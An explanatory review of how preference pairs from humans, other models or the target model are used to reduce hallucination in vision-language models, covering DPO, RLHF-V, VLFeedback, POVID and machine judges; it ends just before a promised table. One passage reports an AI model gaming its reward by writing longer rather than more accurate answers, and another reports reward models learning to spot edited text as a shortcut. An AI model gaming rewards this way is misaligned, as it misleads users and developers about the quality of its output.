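# Self-rewarding, human annotation and additional models as sources of preference data for vision-language models

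## How preference pairs train a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. It can describe a photograph, count the people in it or read out a sign. It can also make statements that the image does not support, such as mentioning a bench when the photograph has none. Researchers call such statements hallucinations.

A common remedy is a last round of training on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same image and prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. The marks can come from human annotators, another model, or the target model (the one being trained). Researchers disagree about which source is best, partly because they disagree about whether a model learns much from a pair of responses it could already tell apart.

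### Why these models hallucinate

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open vision-language model built in the usual way. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features. A projection, which in LLaVA is a single matrix, converts these features into vectors the same size as those the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and prompt as one sequence and generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training leaves the encoder unchanged. It first adjusts only the projection, on 595,000 images with captions, and then the projection and the language model together, on 158,000 sample conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises.

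The language model already has strong habits of word prediction when it is connected to images, because it was trained on text first. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a captioning system that wrote "fork" for an image of a plate of broccoli with no fork. A model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first, while a model given only the image did not predict it. In the vision-language models of 2023, the same habit reflected which objects were common in the training data. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the hallucinated objects it counted were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO, the photograph collection behind most of the training examples.

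The image encoder has often worked correctly when a vision-language model makes a mistake. *NoLan* (2026) reports that LLaVA's encoder can detect objects accurately in cases where the full model gets them wrong. LLaVA-1.5 13B produces "seven" when shown Snow White with six dwarfs, and also when given no picture. Hallucinations also seem to be linked to low attention to the image, attention being the mechanism by which the network draws on earlier parts of its input. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) reports that in 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model from 2023, about 28% of the object words written with the least attention to the image were hallucinations, compared with 9 to 12% of those written with more attention.

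The newest and broadest evidence comes from *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), which covers eleven open models. Whether a model's answer follows the image or its prior expectation depends separately on how clear the image is and how strong the expectation is. A small set of attention heads in the second half of the network carries the visual evidence into the answer. Switching them off makes the answer follow the expectation, but amplifying them makes it follow the image in only 12 to 33% of the cases where it had followed the expectation.

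Language habits do not fully explain hallucinations, some of which start from a misreading of the picture. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asked models about attributes that the pictured objects lacked, and compared each model's answers on the real images with its answers on a blank grey one. The response to the real image explained the false "yes" answers better than the response to the grey one. The language prior still had some predictive value for colours, but none for materials.

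Ordinary training does little to remove either kind, and may add to the problem. Text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 158,000 examples from captions and object positions, without seeing the images, so some of the examples contain errors. Even error-free examples can teach a model to guess, because whoever writes a model answer does not know what the model can make out in the image, as Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They also filtered out 30 to 70% of LLaVA's training data by quality, and the scores on hallucination tests hardly changed. One reason they suggest is that imitation never shows a model what not to write, whereas a rejected response does.

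### The DPO loss

Earlier preference training first fits a separate reward model to the marks and then trains the target model, by reinforcement learning, to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They start from the same goal: a high reward $r$, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the distance (the KL divergence) between the trained model $\pi$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model for that goal has a known form. For an input $x$ and a response $y$,

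$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives the trained model's log-probability for $y$ minus the reference model's, plus $\log Z(x)$, all multiplied by $\beta$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options, makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$, which is very expensive to estimate, is the same for both responses and drops out of the subtraction. The result is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, written here with the image in it:

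$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid m,q) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)$$

Here $m$ is the image, $q$ the text prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)$ is the probability that the target model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the target model from just before this training. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The quantity inside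 $\sigma$ is the implicit reward margin, which measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a dog asleep on a rug beside an armchair, and the prompt asks for a description. The preferred response is "A brown dog sleeps on a rug beside an armchair." The rejected one is "A brown dog sleeps on a rug beside a tennis ball." The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −14 and −12. The difference, −2, is the pair's likelihood gap, so the model was about seven times as likely to write the false sentence as the true one. At the start of training the target and reference models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training moves the target model's log-probabilities to −13 and −15, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is $0.1 \times (1 + 3)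 = 0.4$, and the loss falls to about 0.51.

This sum counts only changes relative to the reference model, so the loss would fall even if both sentences became less likely, as long as the false one did so by more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed in *MDPO* that the preferred response often becomes less likely during DPO.

A larger value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, because a smaller change is enough to bring the loss near zero. For a margin of 2, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 4 when it is 0.5.

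The formula includes the image, but training may not make use of it, because a model can lower this loss by learning which kinds of sentence tend to be preferred. Wang and colleagues deleted every image from 10,000 preference pairs and trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the text alone. It scored about as well on a hallucination test as the version trained with images.

### Who wrote the responses, and who judged them

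Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which the reference model generates both responses and people mark the better one. When the pairs come from another model, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the text it will score. Work on images has mostly departed from this procedure. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* that most preference datasets do not come from the model later trained on them.

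Every pair thus involves two choices, one about who or what writes the two responses and one about who or what judges which is better. The label "human" or "AI" feedback often doesn't make clear which choice it describes. The judge may be a person, a model or a formula, and an outside judge is any judge other than the target model.

Sun and colleagues sampled two answers from their own model and had crowdworkers choose between them. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead had annotators correct the wrong passages in a model's response, then used the corrected text as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. The responses averaged 64 words with fewer than three corrected passages, so most of the preferred text kept the model's own wording. VLFeedback, a dataset of 80,000 examples, contains answers from twelve models, graded by GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model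 of 2023. For POVID's 17,000 examples, GPT-4V added errors to an existing answer, so the preferred answer was known without comparing the two. Amirloo and colleagues also tried having a 34B model judge new samples from the model being trained. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) had the target model both generate and judge the answers, and corrected its judgments with a CLIP score, which measures how well a text matches an image.

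| Writer of the preferred response | Writer of the rejected response | Judge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Target model | People | Sun and colleagues |
| Target model, corrected by people | Target model | People | Yu and colleagues |
| One of twelve models | One of twelve models | GPT-4V | VLFeedback |
| Existing training answer | GPT-4V, adding errors | None needed: the order is built in | POVID |
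| Target model | Target model | Larger model | Amirloo and colleagues |
| Target model | Target model | Target model plus CLIP score | Zhou and colleagues |

The entry "target model" applies only to the model that the pairs were first used to train. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, used the pairs of Sun and colleagues to train LLaVA-1.5, which had not written the responses in them. In such a comparison, the human-judged and self-judged pairs differ in who wrote the responses as well as who judged them, and either could cause a difference in results.

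### How researchers measure hallucination

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It checks the objects in a caption against a list of what the image contains, and comes in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

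A lower CHAIR score is better. The original version covers only 80 kinds of object, and its scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average, and $\text{CHAIR}_S$ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions, using eight different prompts to make the results more stable. It measures the share of responses that contain a hallucinated object and the share of object mentions that are hallucinations.

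*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,004 newly annotated images. It reports a CHAIR score and the share of responses with any hallucination. It also reports coverage, the proportion of the objects in the image that the response mentions, to avoid rewarding models for saying little. GPT-4V hallucinated in more of its responses than Qwen-VL did (30.7% against 23.6%), but it also mentioned far more of the objects in the images (67.1% against 49.4%). AMBER also includes yes/no questions, which extend to attributes and relations between objects.

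POPE, from Li and colleagues, contains only yes/no questions, such as whether there is a chair in the image. Half of the correct answers are "no", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The absent objects are either random, common in the dataset, or often found with something that is in the picture. The last kind is meant to be the hardest.

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions of eight types. GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 6 without seeing the images, using a list of objects and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues found 94% agreement between GPT-4 and humans on whether an answer hallucinates, but they warn that short or evasive answers can score well. Yu and colleagues, who built RLHF-V, found GPT-4 unreliable for this grading because the written notes on the images are incomplete, so they used human graders.

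LLaVA-Bench measures general helpfulness more than hallucination. The version used in most comparisons has 24 images and 60 questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer against a reference answer from text-only GPT-4. LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench both have so few questions that small score differences mean little.

### The dispute

Zhou and colleagues proposed Calibrated Self-Rewarding to address two problems they saw in preference pairs from people or from models such as GPT-4. Such pairs take a lot of resources to make. More seriously, in their view, the pairs do not reflect the target model's own preferences, so the target model can easily tell the preferred response from the rejected one and learns less. They describe their own test of this second point, on 500 samples from LLaVA-1.5 7B, as partial support. The argument also conflates who writes the responses with who judges them. Wording from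 another model may well make a pair easy to tell apart, whoever judges it, but a person who chooses between two of the target model's own responses adds no outside wording.

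## The case for human annotators

In the sleeping dog example, the reference model preferred the false sentence about a tennis ball. People who favour human annotation can therefore accept Zhou and colleagues' complaint that pairs made by others do not reflect the target model's preferences, since the training is meant to change those preferences.

Human judgment is the obvious standard for training, because people will read the model's descriptions and rely on them. Annotators apply that standard directly, whereas a model or a formula can only approximate it. Annotators can also look at a photograph and see whether it contains, say, a tennis ball, while a machine judge may miss the same things as the model whose responses it judges.

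There is some evidence that AI judges have difficulty with images. For *Align Anything*, a 2024 project on preference data for text, images and other media, ten people compared 100 pairs for each type of task. AI judges agreed with them less often when the task went beyond text. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's main image-reading model of 2024, on 170 pairs that people had ranked. It agreed with the human ranking on 74% of them. The test treats the human ranking as correct, so it cannot reveal human mistakes, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. But some of the disagreements were clearly GPT-4o's errors. One geometry question did not give enough information to solve it. The annotators noticed this, but GPT-4o gave the top rank to a response that calculated an answer anyway.

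People can also supply correct answers that are missing from the responses being compared. If both responses misread a clock, choosing the better one does not provide the correct time, but an annotator can write it down.

### Choosing between two responses

Sun and colleagues used human preferences to train LLaVA-RLHF in 2023. They took 10,000 conversations about images that they had kept out of the earlier training and had their model generate new versions of the last answer in each, with some randomness so that the versions differed. Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation and two answers, and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two tied. The whole set of preferences cost about $3,000.

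The choices were then used to train a reward model, in this case a copy of the vision-language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Finally, the target model answered questions from a pool of about 72,000, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

Sun and colleagues had people judge 10,000 pairs of answers, then trained a reward model on those judgments to score all later answers. The reward model inherited a poor link between image and text from the model it was built on, and in early runs it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. Sun and colleagues therefore added five captions of the image or, for some questions, three written explanations of the answer to its input, so that it could check claims against text as well as the image. They also deducted points for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

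In the 7B model, training on human preferences without the added facts raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left MMHal-Bench at 1.8 out of 6. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model earning high rewards with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The full method scored 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. The 0.3 gain on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions is small, and some of it may come from the deductions rather than the captions. Human preferences clearly made the answers more appealing but improved their accuracy much less.

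### Correcting the wrong passages

Yu and colleagues blamed the form of the feedback. Two sampled responses differ in qualities people care about, but also in accidental habits of wording and random phrasing, and a single mark covers all these differences. Long responses often have different merits and errors, so annotators struggle to agree on which is better overall.

For RLHF-V, annotators corrected only the wrong passages in responses that Muffin, a 13B model from 2023, had given to 1,400 prompts. Of these corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes such as colour. The annotators left the rest of each response unchanged, so the original and corrected versions differ almost only in accuracy.

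Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so a few corrected words count for little in a long text. Yu and colleagues replaced this sum with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

Here $x$ is the image and prompt, $y_u$ the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, and $p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ the probability of each token given everything before it. Dividing by $N$ keeps long responses from gaining an advantage. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. If an annotator had replaced "a tennis ball" with "an armchair" in the dog example, and each word were one token, the two new words would make up 20% of the ten-word sentence but 10/18, or 56%, of the weight.

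To measure the effect, people checked responses to 146 prompts for hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of responses with each kind of error.

| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| With corrections, ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| With corrections, weighted | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

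RLHF-V's best-known result, a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, covers only hallucinated objects. All of that improvement came from the human corrections, but half of the overall improvement came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, a standard dataset of image questions with human answers. Giving the corrected segments more weight in training made little difference, just two percentage points, or about three responses out of 146.

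Yu and colleagues also report that 200 corrected responses reduced hallucination about as much as 2,200 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. The corrections had a second advantage in that comparison, because the annotators corrected responses written by Muffin, whereas the responses in the LLaVA-RLHF pairs came from a different model.

Muffin became more accurate, but its LLaVA-Bench scores fell modestly for detailed description (79.7 to 75.3) and complex reasoning (97.7 to 91.6). Its conversation score rose (89.3 to 93.1). The corrected model also mentioned about half as many objects per response as GPT-4V.

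### Larger and broader sets

Both datasets are small. MM-RLHF is larger, with 120,000 pairs, and covers charts, mathematics, video and safety as well as everyday photographs. To build it, Zhang and colleagues started with 10 million examples, grouped them by image similarity and sampled about 30,000 questions across the groups. Several strong 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the responses.

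More than 50 annotators worked on the dataset for two months, while eight specialists checked samples and sent poor work back. The annotators scored each response for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, gave their reasons, and then ranked all the responses to a question. If the responses were all equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one, and if they were all equally good, the annotator made a worse one by inserting errors.

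The set improved conversation and safety far more than it reduced hallucination. After training on it, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, an open model from 2024, won 37% of its comparisons on the conversation test WildVision, up from 15%. Its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40% to 14%. But $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell only from 44.0% to 41.7%, and the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%, although the average score there rose from 3.22 to 4.08. A large human-annotated set does not necessarily reduce hallucination as much as RLHF-V's narrow one did, though LLaVA-OneVision may also have had fewer errors that were easy to remove.

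The annotators' written reasons were useful in addition to their rankings. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the rankings alone, and it ordered all the responses correctly for 50% of the questions in a small test. Training it to write a critique before scoring, with the annotators' reasons as examples, raised this to 57%, or 67% when GPT-4o had expanded those reasons. Supplying the human reasons during the test gave 87%.

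In another comparison, pairs ranked by people beat pairs sampled from LLaVA-OneVision itself and ranked by a reward model. However, stronger models had written the responses in the human-ranked pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human judgment.

Some developers now combine human and machine judgment. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes annotators who rate responses on a five-point scale, using a reward model's ranking as a guide. This makes the ratings faster and more consistent, but part of the consistency may come from annotators following the model's ranking. *CropReward* (2026) describes a set of 106,995 pairs of image crops instead of texts. Five models vote on each pair, and then two, four or six people judge it, with more people for closer votes. The annotators never see the votes, so they can't be influenced by them.

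### Objections and replies

How well annotators agree depends heavily on the question. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of mostly 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 is perfect, on yes/no checks of image data. Annotators still disagreed over matters such as whether an object was white or grey, or whether to accept a plausible detail that the image could not confirm. They agree much less on overall preferences. For *MER 2026*, three trained annotators chose between two descriptions of the emotions in a video and reached a consensus on only 380 of 1,000 samples. Zhang and colleagues give no agreement figure for MM-RLHF, the largest of these sets, which is a serious gap.

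On 300 text-only samples, *TaP* (2025) found higher agreement between language models (over 90%) than between people (nearly 80%). This does not show that models judge better, because they can agree by making the same mistakes. The more useful reply to the objection that annotators disagree is to ask them narrower questions, as RLHF-V did. Discarding disputed pairs also raises agreement, but it removes the hard cases where human judgment matters most.

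There is little direct evidence about annotator fatigue. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked how annotators' speed and quality changed over long sessions, but only on text and with only five people per method. The risk is plausible, because a single long response in MM-RLHF took an annotator several minutes and could differ from the others in one small detail.

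Human preference data covers only the examples annotators are given. MM-RLHF contains few very high-resolution images, and after training on it, LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored slightly lower on a high-resolution test (47.0%, down from 48.4%). Filling every such gap by hand would be too expensive. *MSRL* (2026) still describes human preference data with images as scarce, and proposes training a reward model first on plentiful text-only preferences, then on captions, and last on the scarce image pairs. This raised the model's accuracy on one reward-model benchmark from 76.2% to 80.5%.

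A human correction contains words that the target model did not generate, and RLHF-V gives those words the most weight. The model may then learn to recognise an editor's style instead of an error. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* gives a similar warning about pairs made by inserting errors, a method MM-RLHF's annotators also used to break ties between good responses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found experimental support for this concern in *RLAIF-V*, where replacing a model's own preferred responses with human corrections made the results worse. The objection does not apply to LLaVA-RLHF's method.

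Corrections of a model's errors, such as Muffin's, are most useful for training that same model. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues found that the models used to produce the RLHF-V data hallucinate in different ways from LLaVA-1.5 7B, and they attribute the weak results of training LLaVA-1.5 on that data to this difference. Amirloo and colleagues point out that even data made for the model being trained goes out of date, because training changes the model but not the stored responses. Researchers still reuse old preference pairs. For example, *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) takes 30,000 from *Align Anything*.

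Old corrections keep some of their value. The RLHF-V data reduced the original LLaVA's hallucination rate by about 6% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin, whose training also included VQAv2. A reward model can keep human judgments useful for longer by applying them to new responses, provided it detects hallucinations better than the first reward model in LLaVA-RLHF did.

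## The case for using another model as judge or editor

A capable vision-language model can label several times as many pairs as MM-RLHF's annotators did and give a reason for each score. The larger dataset can cover medical scans, documents and safety prompts that a small human-labelled set leaves out. Developers can use the reasons to see why a label went wrong, and a second model can learn from them.

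The additional model can act as a judge that compares existing responses, or as an editor that changes a response. When it edits, the change itself determines which version is better.

### GPT-4V as judge

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest early dataset of this kind, with 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images. About half the instructions came from general conversation sets. The rest included misleading questions, images full of text, medical images and 2,127 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. At least four models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve, responded to each instruction. The pool included LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and GPT-4V itself.

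GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four responses. It rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and gave a written reason for each rating. Helpfulness is how well the response addresses the request and adds to the user's understanding of the image. Visual faithfulness is how accurately the response reflects the image. Ethical considerations cover safety, privacy, fairness and harm.

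Li, Xie and colleagues averaged the three ratings to decide which response in each pair was preferred. Four responses make six pairs, and discarding ties left 399,400 pairs in total. An unweighted average can reward the wrong response. If two responses have equal ethics ratings, one that scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness beats a more faithful one that scores 3 and 4.

Li, Xie and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7B model from 2023, on the pairs, and called the result Silkie. On MME, a test of yes/no questions, its perception score rose from 1,439 to 1,540 and its cognition score from 363 to 397. Its score on MM-Vet, which combines recognition, reading, knowledge and arithmetic, rose by 9%. Its MMHal-Bench score rose only slightly, from 2.89 to 3.02, but its responses also grew from 22 to 27 words, which gave them more chances to contain errors.

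Two simpler ways of choosing the preferred response worked less well. Always preferring the longest response made the model worse overall than before training. Always preferring GPT-4V's own response gave mixed results, partly because the model began writing detailed answers to questions that required a fixed format. The benefit of using GPT-4V's ratings therefore came from more than favoring long responses or GPT-4V's own style.

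The amount of data also mattered. Results hardly changed when Li, Xie and colleagues trained on less than a fifth of the pairs, but the MM-Vet score rose from 45.1 to 49.9 as they added the rest. This supports the argument from scale for general ability, though RLHF-V reduced hallucination with only 1,400 corrected responses. A large dataset can also dilute the effect of examples on a rare topic. Training on the full set made no significant difference to safety, but training on the safety prompts alone raised the average safety score by 26%.

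To check GPT-4V's labels, people compared the responses in 200 pairs. They agreed with GPT-4V on 76% of the pairs and with each other on 76%. On 200 safety pairs, they agreed with GPT-4V on 71% and with each other on 69%. GPT-4V therefore agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But the disagreements may have different causes, since people may differ over taste while GPT-4V may misread the picture.

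Li, Xie and colleagues report two cases in which every annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. In one, the question was whether a clock with a white frame hung on the wall. It did, but GPT-4V gave the lowest faithfulness rating to the response that said so and the highest to the one that denied it. In the other, GPT-4V preferred a long, rambling description of a barn to a single sentence, even though it had noted that the long one wrongly called the picture black and white. Someone who reads GPT-4V's written reasons can easily find both mistakes.

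The second case fits a bias towards wordy but inaccurate responses, which Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4V may also rate its own responses too highly. It gave them an average of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next best model. GPT-4V was the strongest model in the pool, so the gap may mostly reflect quality, but these ratings cannot separate quality from self-preference.

### GPT-4V as editor

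In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) objected to ranking pairs of responses because both may be wrong. Their method, POVID, uses 17,000 of LLaVA's training answers as the preferred responses and has GPT-4V add mistakes to them to create the rejected ones.

In image descriptions, GPT-4V adds objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, changes the relationships between objects, or alters attributes such as colour. In one example, the picture shows two men in a small boat with a television, and GPT-4V adds fishing poles to the description. For reasoning questions, it puts an error into the explanation and changes the final answer only if the error requires it.

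Some of POVID's preferred answers contain errors, although the method depends on those answers being accurate. In these cases, POVID trains the model to prefer the errors in those answers over GPT-4V's errors.

POVID also gets rejected responses from the target model itself by showing it a noisy image. The method mixes the image $m$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $\tilde m = \sqrt{\bar\xi}\,m + \sqrt{1-\bar\xi}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\xi$ shrinks as the noise increases. The noise makes the image harder to read, so the model relies more on its language habits. For an image of a knife and a plate, moderate noise made "fork" more likely than "plate" as the word after "knife and". With too much noise, the most likely word was "pixel".

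The model does not write this response freely. At each position it receives the preferred answer up to that point and supplies its most probable next word, so the rejected text stays close to the preferred one. The process runs during training, which keeps the errors up to date as the model changes. The loss adds a second rejected term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POVID}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\alpha\,\rho(y_w) - \beta_1\,\rho(y_t) - \beta_2\,\tilde\rho(y_n)\big)\Big]$$

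Here $y_t$ is GPT-4V's edited answer and $y_n$ is the response to the noisy image. The log-ratio $\tilde\rho$ is $\rho$ calculated with the noisy image, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each term. Zhou, Cui and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B, a 2023 model, for three passes over the data with GPT-4V's edits alone, then for one more with both the edits and the noisy-image responses.

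| Rejected responses | $\text{CHAIR}_S$ (%) | $\text{CHAIR}_I$ (%) | POPE | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.9 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4V's edits | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.0 | 2.65 |
| Responses to noisy images | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.2 | 2.54 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.9 | 2.69 |

The planted errors alone produced most of the reduction in hallucinated objects. Scores on the other two tests changed much less, so the benefit may be mostly limited to descriptions of everyday photographs, which also make up much of the training data.

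Amirloo and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of the noisy images on LLaVA-1.6 7B. Adding responses generated from noisy images to 5,000 POVID pairs lowered the model's score from 2.93 to 2.64 on their version of MMHal-Bench, which shows the grader the image. They found that no single noise level suited every image, and that replacing one word at a time often produced nonsense, for example by changing half of a two-word name.

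Their results for planted errors were better. They took 5,000 examples from VLFeedback and replaced each rejected response with a copy of the preferred one into which GPT-4 had inserted mistakes. Training on these pairs gave a score of 3.33 on the same version of MMHal-Bench, compared with 3.00 for 5,000 of the original ranked pairs, but the MM-Vet score was 38.0 instead of 43.2. Editing seems to target accuracy more precisely than ranking does, with some loss of other abilities.

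A planted error may be one that the target model would never make. GPT-4V can list objects that usually appear in a boat, but it has no information about which of them LLaVA tends to hallucinate. Training then lowers the probability of a sentence that the model was already unlikely to write, and the pair may also be too easy to improve the model much.

A model's edits can leave recognisable traces, as human corrections can. Amirloo and colleagues trained a reward model based on LLaVA-1.5 7B on POVID's pairs. It chose correctly on 99% of unseen POVID pairs but on only 24% of RLHF-V's, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model trained on RLHF-V's pairs scored 86% on RLHF-V and 12% on POVID. Each had probably learned to recognise edited text, as Amirloo and colleagues suggest, since the edited version is the worse one in POVID and the better one in RLHF-V. DPO could teach a target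 model the same shortcut, although POVID's lower CHAIR scores indicate that its model also learned something about objects.

### Detecting errors and rewriting them

An editor model can instead remove errors that the target model has made. This is RLHF-V's method with models in place of human annotators. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a proprietary model only to prepare the training data for a cheaper model.

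The target model first wrote long descriptions and answers to reasoning questions. GPT-4 or GPT-4V then checked each sentence, labeled any hallucination as an object, attribute or relationship error, rated its severity from 1 to 3, and explained both decisions. For the descriptions, GPT-4 received a written list of the objects in the image and their positions, which made its labels more accurate. An open vision-language model then learned to produce the same labels.

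The trained detector then found errors in new responses without the proprietary model, and LLaVA rewrote those responses. Each rewrite became the preferred response, and the target model's original the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues produced 16,000 pairs this way, for less than half of what they estimate GPT-4V would have cost.

They also changed the DPO loss to give worse errors more weight. The implicit reward margin becomes $\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - S\,\rho(y_l)]$, where $S$ is the average severity over all the sentences in the rejected response. One major error in a six-sentence response gives $S = 3/6 = 0.5$, so the rejected term counts half as much as in ordinary DPO. A major error in every sentence makes it count three times as much.

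| Model | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object (%) | AMBER, responses with any hallucination (%) | AMBER, objects covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| With rewritten pairs, ordinary DPO | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
| With rewritten pairs, severity weighting | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.0 | 31.0 | 53.2 |
| Silkie | 25.3 | 29.0 | 55.8 |
| With rewritten pairs, severity weighting | 11.0 | 19.0 | 52.4 |

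Both starting models date from 2023. Silkie, which was trained on GPT-4V's ratings of whole responses, is a fair comparison for the last row because it also started from Qwen-VL-Chat. The rewritten pairs reduced hallucination far more than those ratings did. Part of LLaVA-1.5's improvement comes from mentioning slightly fewer objects. The severity weighting added little.

The method needed the detector. When LLaVA rewrote the responses without being told where the errors were, the model trained on the results still hallucinated an object in 42.1% of its responses on Object HalBench. Evidently, LLaVA could fix errors when instructed but could not find most of them by itself. The method was also less effective at reducing mistakes about actions and relationships, which were rare in the training pairs.

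### How accurate machine judges are

The best general-purpose models of 2024 and early 2025 still made many mistakes as judges. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 of them on pairs of outputs that people had labelled according to a stated criterion, such as a preference for more detail. The best commercial judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 66.54% accuracy across seven tasks, including judging generated videos and 3D objects, when judges could declare a tie.

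On written responses to images, the relevant task here, the highest scores were 63.8% with ties and 76.3% without. Jin and colleagues had three people label each pair and discarded those on which they disagreed, so the judges' mistakes are unlikely to be mere differences in taste. Leading models have improved since, so these scores may understate how well the best judges do now.

Reward models trained specifically to judge often do better despite their smaller size. To train one, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, started with GPT-4o's choices between two responses and checked for unreliable ones. A vision-language model captioned each image, and five text-only reward models used the caption to vote on which response was better. If at least four agreed with GPT-4o, the new judge learned from GPT-4o's choice and explanation.

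For the doubtful pairs, the new judge wrote ten judgments of its own. The label came from the text-only models if at least four of them agreed, and otherwise from GPT-4o. Another model scored the judgments for relevance, accuracy, logic and clarity. DPO then trained the judge to prefer the best correct judgment over all the others.

The usual test for these judges is VL-RewardBench, a set of response pairs covering general requests, hallucination, and reasoning. The table combines results from Dai and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and *Learning What Matters* (2026), which proposes another reward model. All figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

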